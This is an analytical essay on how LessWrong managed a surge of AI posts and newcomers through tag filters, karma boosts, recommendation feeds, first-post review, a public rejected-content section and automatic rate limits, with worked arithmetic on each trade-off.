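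The other worry was about the quality of the AI posts themselves. Nobody yet knew how to solve alignment, and work on it kept running into philosophical and political questions on which people reason badly. Arnold believed LessWrong's advantage in this field came from its habits of reasoning. If AI posts crowded out the posts that teach those habits, the AI posts would get worse too, so even someone who cared only about AI had a reason to want the other posts.

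This second argument is easier to dispute. Arnold knew a prominent AI researcher who rejected it. A commenter who worked on AI risk had read only a minority of the Sequences and thought that telling every alignment researcher to read them probably did harm. This commenter argued that people already in the field tended to overrate the Sequences because the field had selected people who liked them. Another reader answered that it was very hard to tell who was contributing anything, because nobody had yet aligned a superintelligence. This reader would therefore sooner trust the judgement of people who had read the Sequences. Neither had more than anecdotal evidence.

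### What readers wanted

The replies to Arnold's post give more support to the first worry. One reader had almost stopped reading AI posts, and visited LessWrong less as a result, because authors rarely cited earlier work. When an idea looked familiar, this reader couldn't tell whether the author had something to add, was trying to explain it better or had unknowingly reinvented it. The reader proposed a norm that AI posts should cite what they build on and state what is new, which would also reduce their number.

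Discussion of AI set off severe anxiety in another reader, who had no technical background, lived in a rural area and saw no way to help. They had hidden the AI tag, but enough AI content still got through that they were close to blocking LessWrong, even though they liked most of the rest. When someone kindly suggested that they could probably contribute to the field, the reader heard it as advice to risk their family's livelihood "so that you can be anxious all the time".

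A third had been on the site since the beginning and came almost entirely for AI. Several others felt the same, and one of them saw everything else as a distracting temptation. Promoting essays on rationality would make the site slightly worse for these people.

Voting was one possible way to keep other subjects visible, and one reader had begun to downvote AI posts more readily. Another objected that correct proofs in harmonic analysis wouldn't deserve downvotes even if they filled LessWrong, and that readers who didn't want them should filter them out. A third defended the downvotes, arguing that if people don't vote for what they want to see, the site can fill with posts that nobody likes but everyone assumes someone else does.

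### Reminders of the older subjects

The team first asked the writer Duncan Sabien to turn a handbook into a series of posts and publish them over a month, which Arnold called an "emergency injection of rationality". The handbook came from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. The series added new rationality posts to the site, but commissioning is expensive, so the team looked for methods that didn't depend on what people were writing at the time.

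Some of these made old writing easier to find. Newcomers had needed several clicks to begin the Sequences and could not easily see which posts they had missed. The team redesigned the library and made the Sequences Highlights, the starter selection, which a person can read in a weekend. It also added a "spotlight" to the home page that recommends one good series at a time. The team had tried something similar in 2017 but kept forgetting to change the recommendation, so this time it wrote software to rotate the recommendations.

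The team also restricted the random archive posts on the home page to Rationality and World Modeling, though Arnold didn't know whether that made sense in the long run. They rewrote the About page to be simpler and to explain why the site had so much about AI.

These changes probably had a small effect. One commenter praised their subtlety, having noticed no deliberate effort, but when someone asked whether the effort had worked, the commenter doubted that it had been much of an influence. Another thought the approach too weak, because writing takes a lot of time and a spotlight on an old series doesn't give anyone a reason to write. LessWrong's free proofreading was one of the main things that had persuaded this person to post.

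### The default boost

In January 2023 the team changed the ranking, using a tool it had built to handle an earlier surge of posts about Covid-19. By mid-March 2020, these made up half of all new posts. *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020) recounts that the team rushed out a tagging system with a single tag so that people could manage them.

By 2022 readers could adjust the ranking of any tag, but many didn't know it. The reader who came only for AI asked Arnold for exactly this feature, and was delighted to learn that it existed. So the team made the buttons more prominent and rewrote the descriptions. *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* (2023) lists the settings:

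| Setting | Treatment of posts with the tag |
|---|---|
| Hidden | They don't appear among the latest posts |
| Reduced | They rank as if they had half their karma |
| Default | They rank by their own karma |
| Promoted | They rank as if they had 25 more karma |
| Other | The reader enters a number: below 1 it multiplies karma, above 1 it adds to it |

At the same time, the team gave Rationality and World Modeling posts 10 extra karma in the ranking for everyone who had never changed their filters. It did not penalize AI posts. In October, a commenter who kept their own AI filter at −25 had advised against making that the default because it would give new users the wrong impression, and had recommended boosting the other subjects instead. The team also welcomed most of the new AI writing. It intended the boost to remind readers that LessWrong was about reasoning well and working on important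 problems, one of which was AI.

### Adding karma or multiplying it

A boost of 10 doesn't help all posts equally. LessWrong's version of the Hacker News formula, as *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives it, divides a post's karma by (age + b)^a, where a and b are constants. The boost changes the karma before the division. Adding 10 turns a post with 5 karma into one with 15, and a post with 100 into one with 110. Multiplying by 1.5 instead would give 7.5 and 150. In general, a bonus of B helps a post more than a multiplier of m does if the post's karma is below

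B / (m − 1),

which is 20 in this case.

The formula also shows how much extra time a boost gives a post. These examples use the values usually quoted for Hacker News, 1.8 for a and 2 for b, and assume that a post's karma stops changing after its first day. With a bonus of 10, the post with 5 karma takes about 46 hours to fall to the score it would have had at 24 hours without the bonus. The post with 100 karma takes about 25 hours. With a multiplier of 1.5, both take about 31 hours.

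The bonus therefore mostly helps posts that few people have voted for. Some of these are new essays by unknown authors, which need time on the home page to get votes. Others are posts that voters have seen and found dull. Arnold had specifically not wanted a flood of mediocre rationality content, and a multiplier gives such posts very little boost.

The bonus also makes the least difference at the top of the page. A rationality post with 100 karma that gets 10 more still ranks below an AI post of the same age with 150, whereas a multiplier of 1.5 would bring it level. AI's share was highest among high-karma posts, so that is where posts on other subjects most needed a boost.

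In the comments on Arnold's post, one reader pointed out that multipliers push a post with negative karma further down, even though someone who has promoted its subject may be the person who should see it. Another replied that the site could simply not apply multipliers to negative scores. Large bonuses make differences in karma matter too little. If someone who wants only AI posts gives them 1,000 extra karma, posts with 5 and 100 karma rank at 1,005 and 1,100, so their order depends almost entirely on age. Multiplying by 100 also puts AI posts first, but the second post still scores 20 times as high as the first.

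Until 2022, the neighbouring EA Forum by default subtracted a fixed 25 karma from posts about the effective altruism movement itself. Karma scores had risen over the years, which weakened the penalty, so the forum switched to a percentage. LessWrong's fixed bonus of 10 has the same weakness. In the January announcement, the LessWrong team also preferred multipliers for both bonuses and penalties, but the additive system already existed and the team had more important things to do than replace it.

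### Why AI posts stayed on LessWrong

Several people had asked Arnold why the team didn't just move AI posts to the Alignment Forum. One reason was that the forum was meant for especially good work, and a researcher could send a colleague a link to it without having to explain the odd assortment of other things on LessWrong. Moving all the AI posts there would spoil that. Arnold also thought a move wouldn't change the underlying situation, since LessWrong's users would still be thinking about AI. And AI and rationality were hard to separate, because asking how to build a perfectly rational mind from scratch is one way to study rationality.

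One commenter still wanted three separate sites, with LessWrong for rationality, the Alignment Forum for AI and the EA Forum for effective altruism. An alignment researcher disagreed and suggested a selective section for rationality instead. The researcher said newcomers to the field needed somewhere to publish and get their questions answered, and the Alignment Forum was not the place for that. Others asked for subforums, but someone would still have to decide what goes on the main page.

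Moving the posts would have most helped readers like the one with anxiety. It would not have addressed Arnold's second worry and might have made it worse, because people who came to write about AI would no longer have run into the posts on how to reason.

### Complaints a year later

By December 2023, the filters had solved the problem for some users who commented in an open feedback thread about LessWrong. One had hidden AI completely and sometimes forgot that other people used the site for it. Another had set the AI filter to −100. A third had hidden the tag but thought the debate had still made the community too fond of untestable political claims.

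An ordinary software developer said many AI posts had become too technical for them to tell whether the posts were right, so they could no longer recommend LessWrong in good faith as a source of rational thinking. The developer wondered whether some voters were also upvoting posts they couldn't judge, and filters can't fix either problem. Another user thought mediocre posts about AI earned high karma far too easily. If both users were right, AI posts were getting more prominence than they deserved, and a bonus of 10 for other subjects was a poor correction.

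Although some users were unhappy, some people who worked on alignment loved the site. One user warned that complaints of decline can also come from an illusion. New readers start with the best posts of many years and then have to wait for new ones, so good posts seem to become rarer even if people are writing them at the same rate.

In the community survey that opened the same month, the average respondent leaned towards thinking LessWrong's focus on AI had been good for the world. This is compatible with the complaints, since a person can believe the AI posts do good and still not enjoy reading them.

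### Recommendations and the feed

The next changes gave different readers different home pages. In April 2024 Bloom, posting as Ruby, announced an experiment with automatic recommendations in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!* The main complaint about the old formula was that it showed only recent posts, although the most important posts for a newcomer were very unlikely to be from the past week or two.

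At first the recommendations seemed to work well. People clicked on them 20–30% more often than a control group clicked on the usual posts. Then the team saw that the software had got these clicks by choosing the posts with the most provocative titles. Votes didn't help, because people voted for those posts at least as readily as for newer ones. The team accepted fewer clicks and made the software draw half of its recommendations from posts more than a year old and only a fifth from the past 30 days. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the standard list then became half recommendations and half latest posts.

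The age rule probably also helped other subjects. In 2024 a large part of the archive dated from before April 2022, when AI made up a much smaller share of posts. But people without accounts, who included most of the newcomers Arnold had feared losing, still saw the latest posts at first.

In May 2025 Bloom went further with *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, a single stream of posts, comments, events and half-finished reading, chosen for each user. He was defensive about it, because he thought feeds such as TikTok's teach people to give up on anything that takes effort. LessWrong sold no advertising, but he admitted that donors like rising activity graphs and that he would get credit for a popular feature. He promised to explain how the feed chose its contents, let people adjust it and steer them towards long posts. He conceded that very few users change their settings, even when they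 would like the result better. Very few change their tag filters either, so the default boost matters more than the list of options suggests.

Some of the first people to try the feed missed the old list of the newest comments. One valued the list for its variety and felt that an algorithm was now constantly manipulating them. Another disliked the feed until they found controls that brought back some of the old behaviour, but still thought they preferred the old version. Bloom later made the feed standard for everyone and didn't expect to restore the list.

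A feed that adapts to a reader's habits can keep AI posts away from people who dislike them. It is less useful for mixing subjects, as Arnold wanted, because it is unlikely to show an essay on history to someone who only clicks on AI posts.

### A month of daily posts

Inkhaven, a residency held in November 2025, brought in new writing rather than rearranging existing posts. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal, which misprints the year as 2026, the residents' roughly 212 posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for the month's other 536, and made up 11 of the top 20. Habryka concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as others to reach the top 20, but these figures make it about three times as likely (11 of 212, or 5.2%, against 9 of 536, or 1.7%).

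The appeal also quotes a user who thought the front page had started to feel "corporate", with authors writing for the lowest common denominator. After Inkhaven began, this user found the range of topics much broader and more interesting. Most of the good discussion had also moved back from short notes to full posts.

The karma figures can't show whether readers reward variety. The participants cared enough about writing to pay for a month of it, and Habryka called them great writers, so they might have done just as well with 212 posts about AI. They also lived and worked alongside other LessWrong users, some of whom probably read and upvoted their posts because they knew them.

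The writers may also have picked their best work for LessWrong. Forty-one people publishing daily for 30 days produce 1,230 pieces, about six times as many as appeared on the site. If they posted the strongest sixth there and left the rest on their own blogs, the average would be high regardless of subject.

The published figures don't include the subjects of the 212 posts. Counting the posts' core tags would show whether Inkhaven broadened the site's range of subjects. Comparing the karma of AI and non-AI posts by the same writers would help show whether readers preferred subjects other than AI, since it would at least remove differences in skill between writers.

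## Deciding which first posts to accept

The boosts and filters only rearrange posts that are already on LessWrong. In April 2023, days after the TIME essay, the moderators also raised the standard for accepting a newcomer's first post or comment.

Before *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, moderators accepted nearly anything that a person seemed to have written in earnest. They usually approved first posts they thought were poor, downvoted them and left the rest to readers. The announcement told users to expect heavier moderation, especially of newcomers, and described two software changes. New users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points to vote. The announcement received 185 comments, according to LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page.

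Arnold compared the site to a university. It has room for undergraduates, who don't have to do original research yet, but it doesn't admit everyone who applies.

### How high to set the bar

Later that month Bloom published a rough scale of quality. He hadn't put much thought into it, he said, but it sets out what the moderators were choosing between:

| Level | Contributions at this level |
|---|---|
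| 7 | Come from the very top researchers |
| 6 | Come from aspiring researchers and other seriously engaged people |
| 5 | Seem new and interesting |
| 4 | Don't ask 101-level questions, the kind that standard introductions answer |
| 3 | Don't seem very wrong or confused |
| 2 | Are reasonably well written, or at least earnest |
| 1 | Come from a human |
| 0 | Are spam |

The old bar was at level 2. Bloom thought anything from 3 to 5 was plausible, and for now he expected to require between 2.5 and 4. The lower end would let in a clear, earnest post that was somewhat confused. The upper end would also keep out beginners' questions, even well-asked ones.

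He argued that the right bar depends on how many new people are arriving. Moderators will make mistakes in telling good posts from bad, and at a given level of skill they can only choose between rejecting more good posts and letting in more bad ones. When few people are joining, the site can tolerate some bad posts. With ten times as many newcomers, it may have to reject many good posts to keep the bad ones from overwhelming it.

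As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 first posts arrive in a month and 10 are good. A moderator accepts 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so LessWrong gains 8 good posts and 9 bad ones. If 1,000 arrive in the same proportions, a moderator with the same acceptance rates lets in 80 good posts and 90 bad ones.

The ratio of good to bad posts from newcomers hasn't changed, but readers see a larger share of bad posts across the site because the number of established users hasn't also grown tenfold. If established users write 100 posts both before and after the increase, all of them good, bad posts rise from 8% of the site's posts to 33%.

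To hold bad posts at 9, the moderator can now accept only 1% of them. In general, if N posts arrive and a share g of them is good, letting in no more than B bad posts means accepting at most a fraction

b = B / (N(1 − g))

of the bad ones. When N grows tenfold, b has to shrink to a tenth. A moderator who gets no better at judging can only manage this by being harder on everything. If the stricter bar passes half of the good posts, LessWrong gains 50 and loses 50, whereas the old bar would have lost only 20. Half may even be optimistic. If the apparent quality of good and bad posts follows two bell curves of equal width, a moderator who starts from 80% and 10% will accept only about 42% of the good posts by the time the figure for bad ones is down to 1%.

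LessWrong is still better off, because it gets 50 good posts, six times as many as before the rush. The 30 authors whom it would have accepted under its old standard are worse off.

A newcomer signing as Richard complained about this sort of loss in *A letter to the Editor*, after reading the moderators' comments on rejected posts. Richard was mainly concerned with posts rejected as machine-written, but the complaint applies to any strict bar. Richard accused the site of inverting Blackstone's ratio, the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the invented example, the stricter bar keeps out 81 more bad posts and 30 more good ones. That is fewer than three bad posts for each good one, far too few to justify the stricter bar by Blackstone's standard. But a rejection does far less harm than a prison sentence, and the author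 can revise the essay or publish it elsewhere.

The example also assumes that the share of good posts stays the same as more newcomers arrive, but Bloom expected publicity to bring people who suited the site less well. If only 5% of the 1,000 posts are good, the original moderator accepts 40 good posts and 95 bad ones, so the ratio of good to bad accepted posts gets worse too.

### What a newcomer had to do

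In the comments on the announcement, a moderator who was about to review several days of submissions described a first post as "something like an admissions-essay". The moderator said it would help a post get accepted if the author explained in about three sentences who it was for and what its main point was, if possible with the strongest piece of evidence.

Fiction and long manifestos were more likely to be rejected, partly because moderators had many first posts to read each day and couldn't read through a long text to find out whether it had a point. One moderator had learned from writing some manifestos, not very good ones, but thought newcomers should first build up some credibility with shorter pieces. Users who asked when they could post long poetic prose first had to show that they could state a point plainly, since many first-time authors didn't seem to be rambling on purpose.

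Posts about AI faced a higher standard because there were so many of them. The moderator recommended Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* and told newcomers to know two standard arguments. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same things, such as computing power or staying switched on. The list also included "AGI Ruin" and Paul Christiano's reply, which disputes much of it.

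Someone whose first attempt at an AI post failed was asked to read background material for about 16 hours, think for about 4 hours about one smaller question they couldn't answer, and write up whatever progress they made. The reading list didn't exist yet. The moderator thought a reader could judge from the result whether the author was likely to be of use, even though 20 hours of work wouldn't make anyone an alignment researcher. The moderator was content to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't do the work.

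The core readings came to more than half a million words. At 250 words a minute, they take about 33 hours, twice the reading in the assignment. One moderator didn't want to require all of the Sequences and doubted that reading them guaranteed a good post. But moderators could still reject a post for a mistake that the Sequences would have prevented, such as treating an AI too much like a human.

Readers disagreed about how much to require of newcomers. One wanted them to know 80–100% of the Sequences, and expected to comment more if they did, because explaining basic concepts is not much fun. Another preferred a lower bar, because most posts get almost no comments and stricter filtering might reduce discussion further. The second reader skipped most of the AI posts, and wondered whether that was why the two saw the problem so differently.

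LessWrong's New User's Guide puts the requirements more gently. A submission's strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and people who repost from their own blogs should write with LessWrong's readers in mind. One reader had complained that the draft read like instructions for auditioning for a "prestigious club", but found the published version much better.

People about to write a first post still saw a notice comparing it to a university application. One user objected that a newcomer who read this would spend too long on revisions, or throw away several decent ideas while waiting for one that was sure to pass. Another replied that nobody calls an orchestra's auditions a waste of time. Arnold shared the first user's worry, because the people who read such notices most carefully may be the ones whose posts would have been fine. Bloom similarly says in the guide that the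 newcomers who least need his advice are the most likely to worry about it, while those who most need it will probably ignore it.

A week after the notice went up, the number of people submitting posts hadn't obviously fallen. The moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day at the time, while two or three a day from newish users met the standard, so roughly four in five were failing. Bloom told newcomers that the bar might be lower than they thought. He was right about the anxious ones, but the typical newcomer must have been overestimating their chances.

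### Votes, review or a separate room

Bloom had considered leaving the decision to readers. Voting spares the moderators work and doesn't depend on the opinions of a handful of people. But it made him sad to see an awful post at −20 karma, because that meant several people had spent time reading it. Such posts also turn up in search results, on tag pages and among recent comments. The team could have hidden them there, but there is little point in publishing a post and then working hard to hide it.

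Votes don't come with reasons, either. One newcomer wrote essays arguing that capitalist competition makes it impossible to align advanced AI, and complained of getting only silence and downvotes. A regular guessed that people had taken the essays for politics and moved on. The regular hadn't really read them, but thought they looked coherent and probably correct. A rejection notice would at least have given the author a reason. Another newcomer, whose first posts had lost karma and drawn criticism, told Bloom that a clear rejection would have been much better than "a death by a thousand cuts".

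Reviewing submissions before they appear solves these problems, but it makes the site depend on moderators' judgement, which Bloom described as "so-so". It also causes delays, so a conversation may be over by the time a moderator approves a newcomer's reply.

A third possibility was to divide the site into a strict section and a permissive one. The early LessWrong had tried this with sections called Main and Discussion, and Bloom thought it had gone badly. Even a permissive section needs someone to keep out the worst submissions, or people stop reading it. For a while Arnold considered sending newcomers who weren't quite good enough to Shortform, LessWrong's area for quick notes, but Bloom disagreed. A commenter supported Bloom, noting that these notes have no titles and get few votes, so readers can't easily pick out the good ones.

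Bloom settled on a mix of review and voting. The moderators would reject posts that clearly fell below their standards, and would approve but downvote posts they disliked but weren't sure were bad. One commenter suggested copying the forum Something Awful, which charges a small one-time fee for an account. A fee would discourage trolls, but it wouldn't stop a sincere person with a confused theory of AI.

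### Beginners' questions

When a large burst of new accounts was arriving, Bloom thought LessWrong should reject basically all beginners' questions about AI. After thinking about it for a while, he changed his mind, finding that it "doesn't feel good" to turn beginners away completely. He wanted them to have somewhere to go, and thought LessWrong might do some good as a sane place to bring the standard questions and objections.

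Screwtape, who runs the community surveys, argued for something similar that November in *The 101 Space You Will Always Have With You* (2023). A group that takes in new members has to keep teaching them what its old members find obvious, even after ten years of doing so, or accept that newcomers will learn it only by accident.

One of Bloom's ideas was a "101 Friendly" tag for posts that assume no background. Some new users would be allowed to comment only on those posts. His example was a post on the basic reasons to expect disaster from AI. A commenter thought Bloom had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner and suggested he show the post to his parents or grandparents.

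Volunteers were already running threads for beginners. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]* invited people to ask questions without any prior knowledge and without looking for an answer first. It asked people answering to be kind, and to think very carefully before downvoting a question. The volunteers, led by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, planned to reuse the answers in an online FAQ called Stampy.

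Someone in that thread asked why an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, wouldn't be safe. Someone replied that if you ask an oracle what code to run to achieve a goal, the code will very probably be an AI that acts on its own. The questioner wanted to know why it wouldn't just be ordinary software. They read both recommended articles, found the conclusion of one barely plausible and dismissed the other as only an analogy. The question is a very old one on LessWrong and could easily have failed review as a first post, but in this thread it led to a real exchange.

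Interest in the threads still faded. LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* index lists 526 comments on a thread opened in June 2022, two days after "AGI Ruin" came out. The thread of April 2023 has 89 comments, May's has 44 and July's has 41. The moderators had begun sending rejected beginners to these threads in April, so activity should have risen. Nine rejected comments a day come to about 270 a month, compared with the May thread's 44 comments, which include answers. Many of the rejected comments weren't questions, but few of the people turned away seem to have used the threads.

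The July 2023 AI thread is the last one in the index, which includes other posts from as late as November 2025. Later AI threads may lack the tag, and beginners can still use the general open threads, where standards are much lower. But the New User's Guide describes the AI threads as frequent, and they seem to have stopped only three months after the moderators started to rely on them.

### The public reject pile

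Bloom was uncomfortable with the idea of a few people deciding behind the scenes who could write on LessWrong. His remedy was the Rejected Content section, which he introduced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023). To reject a submission, a moderator ticks one or more standard reasons, and the author receives a longer explanation of each, sometimes with a personal message. The first set included these:

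| Reason | Typical fault |
|---|---|
| Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content | The post adds no new point or evidence to earlier discussion of AI |
| Not addressing relevant prior discussion | It ignores arguments most readers know, or attacks a position without saying who holds it |
| Missing some rationality basics | It makes no predictions, leaves terms undefined or expresses no uncertainty |
| Clearer Introduction | The opening doesn't reveal the main point |
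| Confusion / muddled reasoning | The premises are strange or the conclusions don't follow |
| Somewhat offtopic crosspost | The author wrote it for a blog and hasn't adapted it |
| Gratuitously Offensive | The explanation reads, in full, "Yo, c'mon." |

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can write to the team, raise it in the monthly open thread or publish a post about the policy. The moderators read most messages from rejected authors but don't promise to answer them.

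The section lets an outsider check the moderators' work. You can read a rejected post, decide whether you would have accepted it, and only then look at the reason. Doing this for a hundred posts gives you an estimate of how often the moderators reject something good. Estimating how often they accept something bad is harder because the section doesn't list accepted first posts. It also leaves out the authors' names, which spares them embarrassment but makes it difficult to see whether any of them later became good contributors.

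Around the end of 2024, LessWrong's *Moderation Log* listed ten recently rejected posts. Moderators had rejected three as low-quality or 101-level AI content and three because they needed a clearer introduction. One of the unclear introductions promised an alternative to the wheel that would lead to flying cars, and another was about thoughts leaving imprints on an ethereal fabric. The rejected comments included "Looks delicious" and "Weild, surely?", which was an attempt to correct someone's spelling.

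A reader who looked through the section when it opened wrote "now my eyes hurt" but had more respect for the moderators afterwards. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Arnold later directed people to the section to see the 10 to 20 posts a day from users who thought they had discovered an emerging mind in a chatbot.

The moderators didn't always agree. Arnold wanted to turn down all fiction from newcomers, because moderators couldn't judge a story by its first few paragraphs and had no time to read the rest. Newcomers could post stories later, once they had proved themselves with something easier to judge. Bloom was more open to fiction but feared that Arnold was right.

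### Criticism from outside

In a draft FAQ for rejected authors, Bloom acknowledged that a site could become an echo chamber if it rejects newcomers who disagree with it. He wrote that the moderators try hard not to reject a submission just because they disagree with it. He advised critics to argue against the reasons people on LessWrong have for a belief as well as the belief itself, because readers are much more interested in a critic who understands why they hold it.

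One reader wanted him to spell out the difference between repeating an old argument and challenging a basic assumption. The reader's example of an old argument was the claim that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. LessWrong's regulars have long answered that the real world presents only a tiny and fairly orderly selection of those problems. Someone who explains what is wrong with this answer is challenging an assumption, while someone who only cites the theorems is repeating an argument that many others have already made.

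Another commenter thought that a critic with a good new argument shouldn't have to mention the old ones. Someone replied that a critic who doesn't know the standard arguments can't tell whether theirs is new, and that a moderator with dozens of such posts to read can't tell either.

An academic who also used LessWrong objected to all this. The academic argued that members resent universities for ignoring them because they lack degrees and publications, yet turn newcomers away for not having read the right blog posts. The academic also said that members reinvent concepts from other fields, and that the site's own canon is harder to learn than an academic subject because it is very long, scattered and partly out of date. In the academic's view, a high bar deters people who have other useful knowledge, and members would understand their own ideas better, and notice more of the flaws, if they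 had to keep explaining them.

A moderator answered that LessWrong was getting too many newcomers to explain everything to them, and that it couldn't let half its posts ignore what its members had already worked out. This is a good reason to limit the number of newcomers, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the site chooses them by the wrong test. A physicist or a historian may have more to add to a debate about AI than someone who has read all the Sequences, and may be less willing to spend 20 hours qualifying to post.

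Defenders of LessWrong point to Christiano's essay on where he disagreed with Yudkowsky, which, according to one commenter, had more karma for a while than any other post. The site does reward some dissent. But Christiano was one of the best-known researchers in the field and didn't need to pass first-post review, so his success doesn't show how an unknown critic would fare.

To apply their distinction, the moderators also have to decide whether an argument is old. The newcomer who wrote the essays on capitalism kept asking where anyone had made the argument before. Readers pointed to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay on how competition forces everyone into results that nobody wants. The newcomer replied that Alexander describes the problem without concluding that alignment is impossible. Telling who was right requires reading both texts closely, and a moderator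 with a long queue can't do that for every submission. Many regulars share the newcomer's main conclusion, that AI will probably kill everyone, so writing something hard to tell apart from familiar work can evidently hurt even newcomers who agree with the site.

### Good posts in the reject pile

Bloom wrote in April 2023 that he had already made some wrong decisions, which other people had caught, and that there were probably more that nobody had noticed. There seems to be no public count of rejections that the moderators later reversed.

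The log from late 2024 has at least two debatable cases. One is a question about computational irreducibility, a property of systems whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than by running them step by step. The author asked whether this limits how intelligent a machine can become, and requested arguments or links to research. The moderators rejected the question for not addressing relevant prior discussion, although the author was asking for that discussion. In the standard explanation of this rejection reason, the moderators suggest asking in an open thread, but the last one for beginners' questions about AI seems to have been posted more than a year earlier.

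The other is a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The only reason the moderators gave is that an abstract should be either "actually short" or split into several paragraphs. They may have had other objections, but an author could fix this one quickly. Academics are probably more likely than others to have this kind of problem. In a later version of the rejection notice, the moderators ask for one short, strong argument instead of a comprehensive essay, and acknowledge that this is "fairly different from common academic norms".

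The fullest account by a rejected author, which blamed an echo chamber, appeared on the EA Forum in August 2023. It came from a newcomer who had proposed a way to measure whether an AI is aligned. By their account, they were first told that the post was too simple, so they added detail, and then that it was too complex, so they cut it down. One moderator then cited a personal policy of not reading the post closely enough to decide on it, and didn't expect to accept any version of it as a first post. The newcomer emailed the team, got no answer, raised the matter in an open thread and was then banned.

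The moderators' account is missing. The first reader to reply on the EA Forum found the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow. The author thanked this reader for the honest criticism and agreed that the paragraphs could be in a better order. The author said they would have simplified the post if LessWrong had given them feedback like that.

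## Slowing, restricting and banning accounts

Some newcomers passed first-post review with one decent comment and then wrote dozens of poor ones. For years the moderators could do little except downvote or ban them, and a ban felt too harsh for someone who was merely tiresome. One moderator recalled that such users' names piled up until the team admitted it wasn't going to act and clicked "approve".

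*"Rate limiting" as a mod tool* (Arnold, 2023) proposed making rate limits, which cap how often a user may post or comment, the moderators' main tool. Arnold wanted to use the least force needed to enforce a decision. Bloom agreed that the team was reluctant to ban people and that it spent a long time justifying each ban. A ban also gives the user no chance to improve. Bloom pointed out that a series of very short bans, with a check on the user after each one, would amount to a rate limit.

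The team could still ban users outright. In August 2025, for example, it banned the long-time commenter Said Achmiz, though that case didn't arise from the influx of newcomers.

### Restrictions on every newcomer

The minimum karma for voting, one of the changes in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, makes it harder for one person to vote from several accounts. That safeguard became more important once votes could restrict a person's account.

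One commenter wanted to ration votes rather than comments, thinking that people with only a few votes might use them to reward good writing instead of to take sides. Another user replied that they would stop voting because deciding how to use a limited number of votes would be too much work, and authors would lose that feedback.

In April 2023, Arnold also proposed limiting newcomers to one comment a day and one post a week by default. A few upvotes would loosen the limit, and reaching 5 or 10 karma would end it. The user Vladimir Nesov objected that newcomers should be able to write their first few comments immediately, and that limits should begin only if readers downvoted or ignored those comments. He also wanted the team to test any rule on the early comments of people who had since become respected members.

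The team had done some of this testing and found that a few good users had received downvotes on their first comments. Arnold guessed that such users would see that the site had standards and take an extra day or so to meet them, but said that evidence that they were giving up would be a reason to reconsider. The team eventually published a looser default of three comments a day and two posts a week.

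### Limits set by hand

In spring 2023 the moderators limited accounts manually. When a fairly new user's last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, a moderator read them and usually limited the user to one comment a day if the comments seemed poor. Users with a better record got more leeway. Arnold's rough standard was at least three posts with 75 or more karma each.

This method produced at least one mistake that the team reversed. After a user wrote about their limit in *LW account restricted*, a moderator looked at their work again, found the comments mostly fine and lifted the limit. The message announcing the limit had been mostly a template. The software also couldn't yet limit posts and comments separately, so a user whose posts had caused concern could no longer comment freely either. The team was spending a couple of person-hours a day on moderation at the time and couldn't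 read everyone's work thoroughly. A user who left without complaining would not have had this second review.

### The automatic limits

Later in 2023 Arnold handed most of this work to software. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (Arnold, 2023) describes limits based on four numbers. The first is the user's total karma. The second is recent karma, the net vote on their last 20 posts and comments, excluding their own votes. The third is last month's karma, the part of recent karma that comes from items published in the past 30 days. The fourth is how many different people have downvoted the user's recent work, which is meant to stop one angry reader from restricting someone alone.

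These were the rules as of 25 January 2025:

| Trigger | Further conditions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower | Total karma below 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 downvoters | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 downvoters | 1 comment a day |
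| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or less | 1 comment every three days |
| Last month's karma −30 or lower | 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30, −45 or −60 | 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 post every two, three or four weeks |
| Last post at −15 or lower | 4 downvoters | 1 post a week |
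| Last post at −45 or lower | 5 downvoters | 1 post every three weeks |

The list isn't entirely consistent. In a note added later, Arnold wrote that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative karma, because downvotes were too unreliable for judging anyone else. But several rows lack that condition, and a ceiling of 500 total karma would be pointless in a rule that covered only users with negative karma. The site's public code determines which limits actually apply.

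The post still had the same list in August 2026. At least one of the rules was in use after January 2025. In the comments around *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, a user who had run into a limit about a year after that update reported finding the rule on the site's moderation page. It allowed three comments a day unless the last 20 items had at least 2 net karma, which matches the third row of the table. The EA Forum adopted the same limits in August 2025, partly because new users were posting a lot of low-quality AI-generated text.

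### How a user gets into a limit and out again

A hypothetical newcomer, Mara, starts with no karma and can write three comments a day. Her first six comments earn 2 karma each, which brings her to 12 and lifts the limit. She then gets into an argument, and four people downvote three of her comments to −5 each. Her total and recent karma are now both −3, so she can write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

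If her next comment earns 2 karma, she rises from −3 to −1 and is still restricted. If she earns another 2 the next day, she reaches 1 and may write three comments a day again. Two more such comments take her to 5 and end the limit, which can happen by the second day if people vote quickly. If nobody votes on her new comments, she stays at −3 and the limit never expires. Arnold says most comments get no votes.

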